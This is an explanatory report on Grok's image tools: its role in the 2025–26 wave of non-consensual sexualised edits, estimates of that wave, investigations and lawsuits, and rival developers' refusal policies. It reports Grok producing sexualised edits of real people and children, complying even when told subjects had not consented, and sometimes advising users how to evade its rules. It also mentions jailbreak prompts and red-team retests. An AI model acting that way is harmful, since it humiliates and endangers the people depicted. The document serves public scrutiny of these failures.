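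OpenAI blocked 17% of the requests, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. But OpenAI was much stricter than its block rate suggests, because it also rewrote the prompts it let through. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for an unnamed "Caucasian male politician". Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% did after rewriting, so OpenAI's customers almost never got the person they had asked for.

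Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when it began blocking about 64% of the prompts, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets, without any clear change to its policy. It returned to its earlier leniency two weeks after the election.

In August 2024, Grok was more permissive than ChatGPT about images of politicians, but it was not unusual among image generators. StarryAI blocked nothing throughout the campaign, and Stability AI was similarly permissive for most of it. Grok was more distinctive in being built into X, where users could show a picture to a political audience without leaving the site.

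### Aurora and spicy mode

In December 2024, xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. Aurora generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence, and it accepts both images and text as input. At first, users mainly noticed its realistic pictures of public figures, which it produced as freely as Flux had. Image input became more important later, because editing a photograph requires it.

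By May 2025, X users were asking Grok to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis or lingerie. A surge in these requests made the practice notorious seven months later, so xAI had time to respond before then.

Aurora is a closed model: xAI runs it on its own computers and can add filters that users can't remove. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists it with Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models as closed systems that people can use to make non-consensual intimate images. Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent this unless the developer also uses its control over the model to do so.

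Grok Imagine, which made short videos as well as images, followed in August 2025. TechSpot dates the launch of Spicy mode to the same month. A technology journalist who tried it at launch reported that it had turned a picture of Taylor Swift into a video of her topless, although the journalist hadn't asked for nudity. xAI's own usage policy forbade such content.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta blocked sexual requests at the time. xAI could have offered a sexual mode and still protected real people as those companies did, by restricting it to invented adults. Enforcing that restriction is difficult when users can upload any face, but a filter should have little difficulty blocking an unrequested sexual video of one of the most famous women in the world.

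### One click on somebody else's photograph

The fourth release was a button that let anyone on X have Grok edit a picture someone else had posted. Musk encouraged people to try the new feature on 24 December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026). Users could also reply to the picture, mention Grok's account and describe the change they wanted, and Grok would post the edited version in the thread. Neither method required a subscription.

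Many users wanted to see women with fewer clothes on. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

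Musk's posts probably enlarged the trend, but they don't seem to have started it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates the start of the surge to 29 December and puts the total from then until 8 January at 4.6 million images. If the two totals are comparable, Grok made roughly 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, which is most of the Times's figure for the nine days before Musk's posts.

X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

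Rivals' safeguards were also imperfect. Ding and colleagues cite the magazine WIRED's finding that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. But those chatbots gave the picture to the person who asked for it, who then had to decide whether to show it to anyone.

### Why a public reply is different

When someone asks for a picture of a politician from a written description, the model has to draw the face from what it learned in training. This works for people who appear in many photographs online, but not for someone like a nurse in Leeds, whose face the model has never learned. Older text-to-image tools therefore protected most private people by accident. An editing tool removes that protection because the user provides a photograph of the person's face.

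*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, covers a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. People appeared in 94% of them, but an AI model recognised a public figure in only 6%. Bouchaud concludes that the overwhelming majority probably showed ordinary users or little-known influencers. The model will have missed some minor celebrities, but hardly enough to change that conclusion.

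Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. When the mention was in a reply, it came from someone other than the author of the original post 97.5% of the time. This figure covers every use of Grok, including requests to check a claim, not just image requests, which made up about a quarter or more of all mentions.

Several teenagers posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users, mostly men judging by their profiles, then replied with requests for sexual or degrading versions. Grok complied in every case Bouchaud describes.

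Less effort also means that more people will make these images. The face-swapping programs of the late 2010s took technical skill. Later users could train a model to reproduce a particular person, but needed around 20 photographs, according to research summarised in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Commercial "nudify" sites cut this to one upload and a payment. On X, the photograph was already on the screen and the tool was free, so someone who would never have looked for a nudify site could make an image on a whim.

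Grok both generated the images and posted them in the comments on X. Making a fake and distributing it had usually been separate acts on separate services, and Ding and colleagues treat them as separate stages in their map of the technology behind this abuse. A woman's followers, colleagues or relatives could come across the edited picture beneath the original. Everyone else reading the thread could see that the request had worked and try it on another photograph.

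This gave the person in the picture almost no chance to prevent the harm. One woman quoted by Conger and colleagues could only write under an image of herself that she hadn't given permission and wanted it deleted. Ding and colleagues review research on the harms of such images, which include psychological distress, lost money and damaged reputations. Many victims also withdraw from online life to avoid more harassment.

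X said users were responsible. A spokesperson told the press that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for Grok's outputs. But an ordinary uploader already has the illegal picture, whereas Grok made and posted it for users who had only asked for it, and suspending them afterwards doesn't undo the first publication.

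### Where the three-million figure comes from

The most quoted measurement of the wave is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that time and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones.

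An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. The tool flagged 12,995 images, about 65% of the sample.

Each image in the sample of 20,000 represents about 231 images on X, because the published results imply a total of 4.62 million (rounded to 4.6 million on the page). Multiplying 12,995 by 231 gives about 3.0 million, and the published figure is 3,002,712. That is an average of about 190 images a minute over the 11 days.

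The random sample is so large that sampling error is small. The 95% margin of error is about two thirds of a percentage point either way, or roughly 30,000 images on an estimate of 3 million.

The tool's mistakes matter more. Its F1 score was 95%. This score combines the share of flagged images that really were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the mistakes were false alarms and about 3.3 million if they were all misses, so "about 3 million" is a fair summary under the nonprofit's definition.

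However, the estimate of three million sexualised images uses a broad definition. It would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, an invented woman on a beach, or a swimwear model's holiday photograph with a new background. The researchers didn't have the prompts or the original pictures, and they say they can't tell how many people had consented or how many originals were already sexualised. The number of non-consensual images is therefore unknown.

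### The figure for children

The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on much less evidence. An AI-assisted process picked out candidates from the same sample, and people then confirmed that 101 of them, or about 0.5% of the sample, showed somebody clearly under 18. Multiplying 101 by 231 gives roughly 23,300, close to the published figure of 23,338.

A count of 101 is small enough for chance to affect it noticeably. In a random sample, such a count typically varies by about its square root, here 10, and twice that gives a rough 95% range. A repeat of the exercise could easily find between 81 and 121 images, which would scale up to between 19,000 and 28,000. The relative uncertainty is about 20%, compared with 1% for the larger figure, so giving the estimate as 23,338 overstates its precision.

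Errors of judgement also affect the figure. The manual check should have removed many false alarms, but the figure still leaves out images that the AI-assisted process missed. It also leaves out older teenagers who could pass for adults, because they would not have counted as "clearly" under 18. On the other hand, reviewers can mistake a young-looking adult for a child, and a picture generated from text may show a child who doesn't exist.

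Bouchaud's sample gives a lower rate. The AI model classified 2% of his 20,000 images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger, though most of these were not sexualised. He checked them by hand and found 30 young women or girls in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the other rate. At that rate, 4.62 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind.

The two rates are compatible. Bouchaud's images mostly came from before the peak, he didn't draw them at random, and minimal clothing is a narrower category than the nonprofit's. The rates depend heavily on the definition and the dates, so this evidence can support little more than a range of several thousand to a few tens of thousands.

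The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 23,000 includes images of children in swimwear, so it is not a count of child sexual abuse images in the legal sense. Its researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material. The British-based Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter category. In 2025, the foundation's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Because the two figures count different things, they do not show that Grok made three times a year's worth of abuse material in 11 days.

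However, some of the sampled images were clearly altered pictures of real children. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, one began as a schoolgirl's selfie, and others showed four child actors. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children were still on X. Musk had said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That could be true, but it doesn't address images of children in bikinis.

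### Other counts of the same wave

Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending when the estimate came out. Readers who suspect the nonprofit of bias against Musk can compare its estimate with other counts.

The best comparison is the Times investigation by Conger and colleagues, who got the total number of images, 4.4 million, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one AI model to detect women and another to classify images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

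| Count | Dates | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone | 65%, about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 images |
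| Genevieve Oh, in TechSpot | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexualised images | 85% of Grok's images |

The first two estimates differ by 1.2 million partly because the Times left out men, covered two fewer days and chose a conservative method. Bouchaud found that 19% of the people in minimal clothing were not women, so leaving out men alone could account for several hundred thousand images.

The independent researcher Oh found the highest share of sexualised images but a lower volume, about 6,700 an hour, compared with the nonprofit's average of 190 a minute, or 11,400 an hour. Oh may have captured only part of Grok's output, or her 24 hours may have been quieter than average. Even so, her hourly count was about 84 times the combined output of the five leading deepfake sites.

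Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reports that the AI detection company Copyleaks identified about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative. The estimate covers only the stream of images the company was observing, so nobody can scale it up to all of Grok's output without knowing what share those images made up.

None of these counts shows how many of the people pictured had consented. But if only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't agreed, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. MrDeepFakes, for years one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Its videos were far more explicit than a bikini edit, so the two are comparable only in volume.

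### Outside the public replies

These counts cover only what Grok posted on X. Sexualised edits there declined in January, after xAI restricted editing. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by 13 and 14 January.

The images that people made privately with Grok Imagine were far more explicit, with full nudity and sexual acts. Researchers who recovered about 800 of these images and videos judged that almost a tenth showed very young-looking, photorealistic people in sexual activity. The sample included only files that had become public through shared links, so it can't show how common such content is across the tool. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation also linked Grok's app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Sexual imagery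 of children is more serious than most of what appeared on X, and nobody outside xAI can count how much the tool has produced.

Some of the sexualised content stayed online for months. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026, WIRED went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women and a politician. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content.

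Defenders of xAI can fairly say that this abuse predates Grok and would continue without it. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says the problem on X goes far beyond Grok. Cui and colleagues studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request fake nudes, and identified 24,105 such images and videos over six weeks in early 2026. Open models that anyone can download had produced most of the videos and a large share of the images.

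Their study also found that private people made up 55.8% of targets, against 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that change reflects different sources, because the earlier studies drew on MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. Still, there is evidently a large demand for fake nudes of acquaintances, and much of it would go elsewhere if Grok refused. But the 14-fold jump in nine days suggests that many casual users on X made these images because a free button had appeared under the photograph.

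### Satire and humiliation

There is a good case for letting Grok draw politicians. Mocking the powerful with pictures is much older than photography, and it often depends on showing a recognisable person in a situation that never happened. In 2024, OpenAI's rewriting of prompts made this nearly impossible with its tools. An artist who asked for a senator asleep on a pile of money would have got a picture of a stranger instead. OpenAI has since relaxed its rule on public figures.

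An AI image of Emmanuel Macron or Narendra Modi isn't necessarily disinformation. It depends on whether viewers take it for a record of something that happened. Bouchaud therefore seems too quick to see a danger in the many political leaders Grok depicted, and to take them as a sign that nothing stopped users from making propaganda. Greene and colleagues mention AI images of Harris as a communist, which few people would mistake for news, and of Trump embracing the health official Anthony Fauci, which Ron DeSantis's campaign put in a video. The Trump image could mislead a voter. Labels would help with pictures of that kind, as would blocking depictions of a narrow set of false events, such as arrests and ballot fraud.

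When someone edits a photograph to undress a woman, labelling the image as fake does not help her. Everyone in the thread already knows it is fake because they can read the request above it. The edit still humiliates her, and it makes no point about anything she has done. Some edits had little to do with sex. According to a timeline of the wave by the technology site Futurism, users put swastika bikinis on images of women, including a Holocaust survivor. Users also had Grok add a bikini to an image of the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had just killed in Minneapolis.

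Sexualised images of real people don't become satire because the person is a public figure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found Kamala Harris and Sweden's deputy prime minister among the people in Grok's sexualised images. Ding and colleagues report that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project found fake intimate images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women, on deepfake sites. If women who enter politics are treated this way and men hardly ever are, it harms public debate as well as the women themselves.

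A developer can therefore be permissive about images of politicians and strict about sexualised edits of any real person, and the two policies rarely conflict. The strict rule would block some good jokes, such as a vain president shown as the emperor with no clothes. It would also have blocked Musk's bikini picture, which harmed nobody because he was happy to post it himself. But an image filter has only the photograph and the request, and neither can establish whether the person shown has agreed.

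## How Grok's image rules were tightened and challenged in law

xAI began tightening Grok's image rules in January 2026, less than two weeks after the surge in sexualised edits started. It kept changing them through the year, often for one country or one version of Grok at a time. Meanwhile, regulators and courts have been asking whether xAI and X broke the law, and they have yet to give a final answer.

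### The January restrictions

On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) presents this as a response to bans and investigations abroad. The limit shut out many of the casual users behind the surge, but it didn't change what Grok would do for anyone who paid. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that the technology site MediaNama saw Grok's account on X still editing photographs to undress women. Only verified subscribers could edit images, and Grok treated some paid accounts more strictly than others.

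Charging for a tool can discourage abuse, because subscribers have a payment card on file and are easier to trace. But it doesn't protect the woman in the photograph from someone who is willing to pay and doesn't expect anyone to try to trace them.

In mid-January, xAI said that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis for any user, including subscribers. It also said it had blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", as quoted in NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*. Unlike the restriction on editing, this block did not cover places that have no law against such pictures. It followed the same principle as xAI's usage policy, that the law should set the limit. That principle works badly for pictures, because the law that counts is presumably the one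 where the user is. The block would then give a woman in a country with strict rules no protection from a user in a country without them, even if her own friends could see the result.

Virginia's attorney general later alleged that, even after X announced its changes, people could still make sexualised images of real people on Grok's separate app and website.

### The Reuters retest

On 3 February, Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported a test of the new restrictions by nine Reuters journalists. According to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, six men and three women uploaded photographs for Grok to alter. In some prompts they told Grok that the person in the photograph hadn't consented, and in others that they wanted to humiliate the person. The Independent's *Grok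 generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that Grok edited photographs even after the reporters said the people in them were victims of abuse.

According to Particle.news, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one. Better safeguards might explain the drop, but with so few prompts it could easily be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

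The reporters were testing Grok's limits, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users got such images. The test is still more damaging to xAI than the bikini edits were, because the requests no longer left consent unclear. The reporters said outright that there was none, and Grok often produced the images anyway.

X's restrictions had some effect in public, according to dev.ua, but Grok did not apply them in private chats. The public restrictions spare a woman from finding an image of herself in the replies to her own post, but a user can still make one in a private chat, save it and post it elsewhere. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the images.

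### What xAI changed for Britain

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It could not investigate whether people were creating illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Ofcom (2026) disclosed in October that xAI had made changes to that service anyway.

In one of the changes, made in January, xAI blocked people from using standalone Grok to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes, such as bikinis. This is hard to reconcile with what Reuters found within weeks. The block may have started after the reporters' tests, covered only British users, or not worked well. Ofcom doesn't give enough detail to show which explanation is right.

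xAI added two more restrictions later in the year, after further talks with Ofcom. People with British IP addresses (the network addresses that roughly indicate where a device is) can no longer use Grok's image technology to view, generate or share pornographic content, either in the app or through links. The companions, including Ani, may no longer have sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain.

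Ofcom wanted these changes to protect children, but they apply to everyone in the country. xAI could have checked users' ages and kept the features for adults. Instead it switched them off, largely because it had no reliable way to tell adults from children, so British adults have lost features they could lawfully use. The restrictions are also fairly easy to get around, since a virtual private network can make a British user appear to be in another country.

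### National blocks and open investigations

Some governments restricted Grok without waiting for an investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans in January, and the Philippines also blocked it. A block takes effect at once and puts pressure on the company, but it also cuts off people who use Grok for homework or translation, and it doesn't stop people elsewhere from editing photographs of the country's citizens.

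Ofcom's investigation of X is slower and could cost the company far more. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. As well as whether Grok made illegal pictures, Ofcom has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about those reports.

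In October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom said it would now decide, on the evidence it had gathered, whether X had complied with its duties. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision.

During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes see age-restricted pornography on X. X changed its service, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case, though it still monitors the age checks.

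The European Commission is investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treated the case as still open on 3 December. Vergnolle writes that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

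Much may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that each either belongs to X's service or is a related system, so X should have assessed them all. Her argument is convincing for the Grok account that replies in X's threads. X would have a better argument about the standalone app, which people can use without opening X. Vergnolle overstates the evidence when she states as fact that Grok made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, because that estimate covers a broader category.

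Commission cases under this law rarely end in a fine. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach so far, but fines against only three companies. One of them is X, which the Commission fined €120 million before the surge in Grok images.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material too. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says that the EU introduced the ban after the international outrage over Grok.

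A ban on apps built to undress people would be simple to write. Grok is harder to cover because it does many other things, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the test that lawmakers wrote for such systems. A provider can break the ban without intending its system for this use if both of these conditions hold:

- The banned output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification.
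- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse once people observe or report it.

Judging by the unrequested video of Taylor Swift, Grok's Spicy mode would probably have met the first condition at its launch. Whether Grok now breaks the ban depends on its safeguards. "Reliably" sets a high standard, and a system that failed as often as Grok did in the Reuters retest would struggle to meet it, if the pictures were explicit enough for the ban to apply.

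Many of the pictures that caused the outcry may not have been explicit enough to fall under the ban. UA.News gives the example of a fake image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Such an image doesn't obviously show intimate parts or sexual activity. xAI's own usage policy is stricter on paper, since it probably covers bikini edits. The Commission's draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, may clarify how far the ban extends.

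A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible that day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act. Enforcement has therefore begun with finding out how dedicated undressing apps spread, and Grok may not be tested under the new rule for some time.

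### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first American states to sue over Grok's images. The defendants include SpaceX, its AI subsidiary and X. Both states accuse the companies under consumer protection law of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. The City of Baltimore had made a similar claim in March, The Jerusalem Post reported.

Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) notes that the allegations remain unproven. Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, writes in his complaint that for Musk's companies, "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". He argues that Grok was lagging behind its competitors and that xAI, wanting to push it to tens of millions of new users, stripped out industry-standard protections and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. On his account, Grok's permissiveness was its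 commercial advantage, and limiting image generation to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

Some of these allegations have more outside support than others.

| Virginia's allegation | Evidence outside the lawsuit |
|---|---|
| xAI used permissiveness to attract users | xAI openly marketed Grok this way; nothing public shows that it wanted people to undress strangers |
| X misled users in January about what its changes would prevent | Reuters found that Grok still made such images in private chats; the promise to stop edits for all users covered Grok's account on X |
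| xAI profited from abuse by paying users | Paying users kept access; nobody outside the company knows how much they paid for this purpose |
| Grok's system prompt was lax about age and sex | Virginia quotes prompts that xAI published, so others can check the wording |
| Most major rivals blocked sexualised images | Three rivals refused Reuters' requests; WIRED found that people had got bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini |

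The prompt is the easiest of these to verify. According to Virginia, xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Although these words can refer to adults, as when people call women girls, it was reckless to give this instruction to an image generator with few other limits on sexual content, because a wrong guess about age results in a sexual picture of a child.

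The claim about motive is harder to prove. A customer may use Spicy mode to make nude pictures of invented adults without wanting to harm anybody. To show that weak protection of real people was itself the attraction, Virginia would need evidence that xAI knew how people were using the tool and let them continue because it brought in traffic. Company emails might show that. Virginia also quotes the launch promise to answer "spicy questions", but that promise was not about images.

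Rankin notes that both complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism, so they add less new evidence than their length might suggest. But Virginia ran some tests of its own, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that investigators in Jones's office found that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users on how to evade them.

Virginia is seeking a court order against the practices, the return of any gains from them and $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon has made a similar request. The total penalty in Virginia would depend on what the court counts as a violation. A million misled users would come to $2.5 billion if each counted separately, while five misleading statements would come to $12,500.

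### The company's reply

In response, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it does not tolerate such content or explicit images of people who haven't consented. It blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool and said it had acted promptly to stop them. According to Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*, it also said automated systems check every prompt before Grok generates an image and then check every resulting image. xAI says it acts against the accounts of people who try to get around these checks and notifies the police where appropriate.

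If every prompt and image now goes through such a check, xAI has stronger safeguards than it had in January. The reply is convincing about some of the worst content, because Virginia itself alleges that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to get past a model's limits. It is much less convincing about the original surge. People who replied to a photograph and asked Grok in plain words to put the woman in a bikini were not evading any limits, and Grok did what they asked.

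xAI has also gone to court against users. SpaceX is suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, NDTV reports. More than a dozen individuals are suing the company in turn, over sexual images that they say Grok made of them as adults or as minors.

One of those cases is a proposed class action filed in California in January. The plaintiffs allege that Spicy mode almost always showed a woman naked from the waist up, even when the user hadn't asked for nudity. If they can prove that users got these images without defeating a safeguard, xAI's main defence won't help much. In September the judge refused to move the case to Texas or put it on hold.

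### Minnesota's law

xAI has had more success against a state law. Minnesota allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use when a company's AI tool lets people alter pictures of real people to expose intimate body parts. xAI sued the state's attorney general in July to block the law. A federal judge turned down its request for a preliminary injunction on 4 September, but the Eighth Circuit appeals court granted one on 2 October while the appeal continues.

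xAI calls the law "overbroad" and says it could punish companies over harmless images. It has a point about the size of the penalty. At half a million dollars a time, even a small error rate would be ruinous for a tool that makes billions of images a month, and a cautious company might stop editing photographs of people altogether. xAI told the court that it would disable Grok's image editing for users in Minnesota. Blocking the law does nothing to help people whose pictures users have already altered, but an injunction pending appeal isn't a final ruling that the law is invalid.

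### Jess Asato's claim

After Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, condemned Grok in January, users made fake images of her in a bikini and a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". In June she filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London, as The Star's *UK MP sues Musk's xAI over fake sexualised images* (2026) reported.

She is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Her case concerns how xAI designed and trained Grok, so it doesn't depend on identifying the people who typed the prompts. In *Who answers for AI*, the law firm Slaughter and May says it believes this is the first claim of its kind in English law over non-consensual intimate deepfakes.

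xAI denies liability. It argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach someone's right to privacy. There is some logic to this, because a privacy claim usually concerns something true that a person wanted to keep to themselves, and nobody learned a true fact about Asato from the video. But data protection law covers inaccurate information about people as well as accurate information. The argument also misses the humiliation, which doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture.

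Asato wants a court order requiring xAI to "implement effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her, according to GDN Online. Doing this for one person would be awkward, because Grok would have to recognise her face from any angle in every photograph that anyone uploads, and xAI would have to keep a record of her face for comparison. Refusing sexualised edits of all real people would be simpler. Her lawyers say the case could have consequences for every AI developer. The court has not yet ruled on her claim.

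### Which defaults are strict now

xAI's rules are now strict about sexual images of children and explicit images of real people. It bans both everywhere and says that it checks for them automatically. The checks still fail sometimes, as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September.

The rules are less clear about pictures that are revealing but not explicit. Editing a photo to put a stranger in a bikini probably breaks the usage policy, and xAI promised in January that Grok's account on X would refuse such edits for everyone. But xAI limited its block on generating revealing pictures to places where they are illegal, and its November statement mentions only explicit pictures. The result of requesting such an edit today may depend on the user's country and on whether they use X or the app.

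Sexual images of invented adults and sexual conversations with the companions remain available in most countries. Britain is the main exception. Australia is the only country where xAI's terms require an age check for adult material. Grok will still draw politicians in scenes that never happened, as long as the picture isn't sexual and isn't judged to show them "in a false light".

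## How other developers' rules and refusals changed

In 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic each reported that their newer models refused less or that they were training models to refuse less. OpenAI also loosened its rule on pictures of public figures and announced erotica for adults. It shelved the erotica after five months, and in 2026 it added new protections for children.

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
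|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Commits its rules for model behaviour to "intellectual freedom" | Looser |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Allows images of public figures unless they opt out | Looser |
| April 2025 | Meta | Reports fewer refusals on debated topics in Llama 4 | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Reports fewer outright refusals of ambiguous requests in Claude Sonnet 4 | Looser |
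| 2025 | Google | Works on reducing refusals of benign requests in Gemini 2.5 | Looser |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Trains GPT-5 to give safe partial answers in place of some refusals | Mostly looser |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Announces erotica for adults | No change in the end |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Starts rolling out age prediction | Stricter for minors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launches a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 | Stricter for minors |
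| November 2026 | OpenAI | Adds warnings and 24-hour suspensions for requests for child abuse material | Stricter enforcement |

### OpenAI's "intellectual freedom"

OpenAI first published its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, in May 2024. It released a major revision on 12 February 2025 and explained it in a post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

The revision "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom". OpenAI defined this as the idea that AI should empower people to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", however controversial the topic. OpenAI reasoned that AI tools increasingly shape public debate, so progress depends on a free exchange of information and perspectives. It also credited its own research and outside feedback on the first version.

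The most practical change is in a section called "Stay in bounds", which OpenAI intended as a complete list of reasons for its models to refuse. A model that sticks to the list can't turn down a request just because the subject is awkward. For example, OpenAI said the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

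OpenAI set the limit at significant harm to the user or others. xAI's basic refusal policy that year depended on whether the user clearly intended to do harm or break the law. A dangerous question from an innocent user could therefore violate OpenAI's rule but not xAI's.

OpenAI's wording also covers discussion more clearly than advocacy. OpenAI wrote that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion", but a model can discuss reparations and still decline to write a Facebook post against them. GPT-5's results in the test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues are consistent with this, since it refused only requests for posts.

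OpenAI tested its models on a set of difficult prompts and said they followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It credited most of the improvement to better training and some to changes in the rules. The prompts covered the whole Model Spec, including accuracy and conversational style, so the results don't show how much refusals fell.

The company also said it would no longer write a post about every revision. Anyone can still compare the versions it publishes, but it may not give reasons for later changes.

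### Pictures of public figures

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as significantly more capable than the earlier DALL·E 3 models and able to produce photorealistic pictures and transform user-supplied images.

During the 2024 election campaign, OpenAI mostly kept politicians out of DALL·E 3's pictures by rewriting requests to remove their names. Its new rule for ChatGPT images let users depict public figures who had not opted out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called the rule much more permissive than the DALL·E policy.

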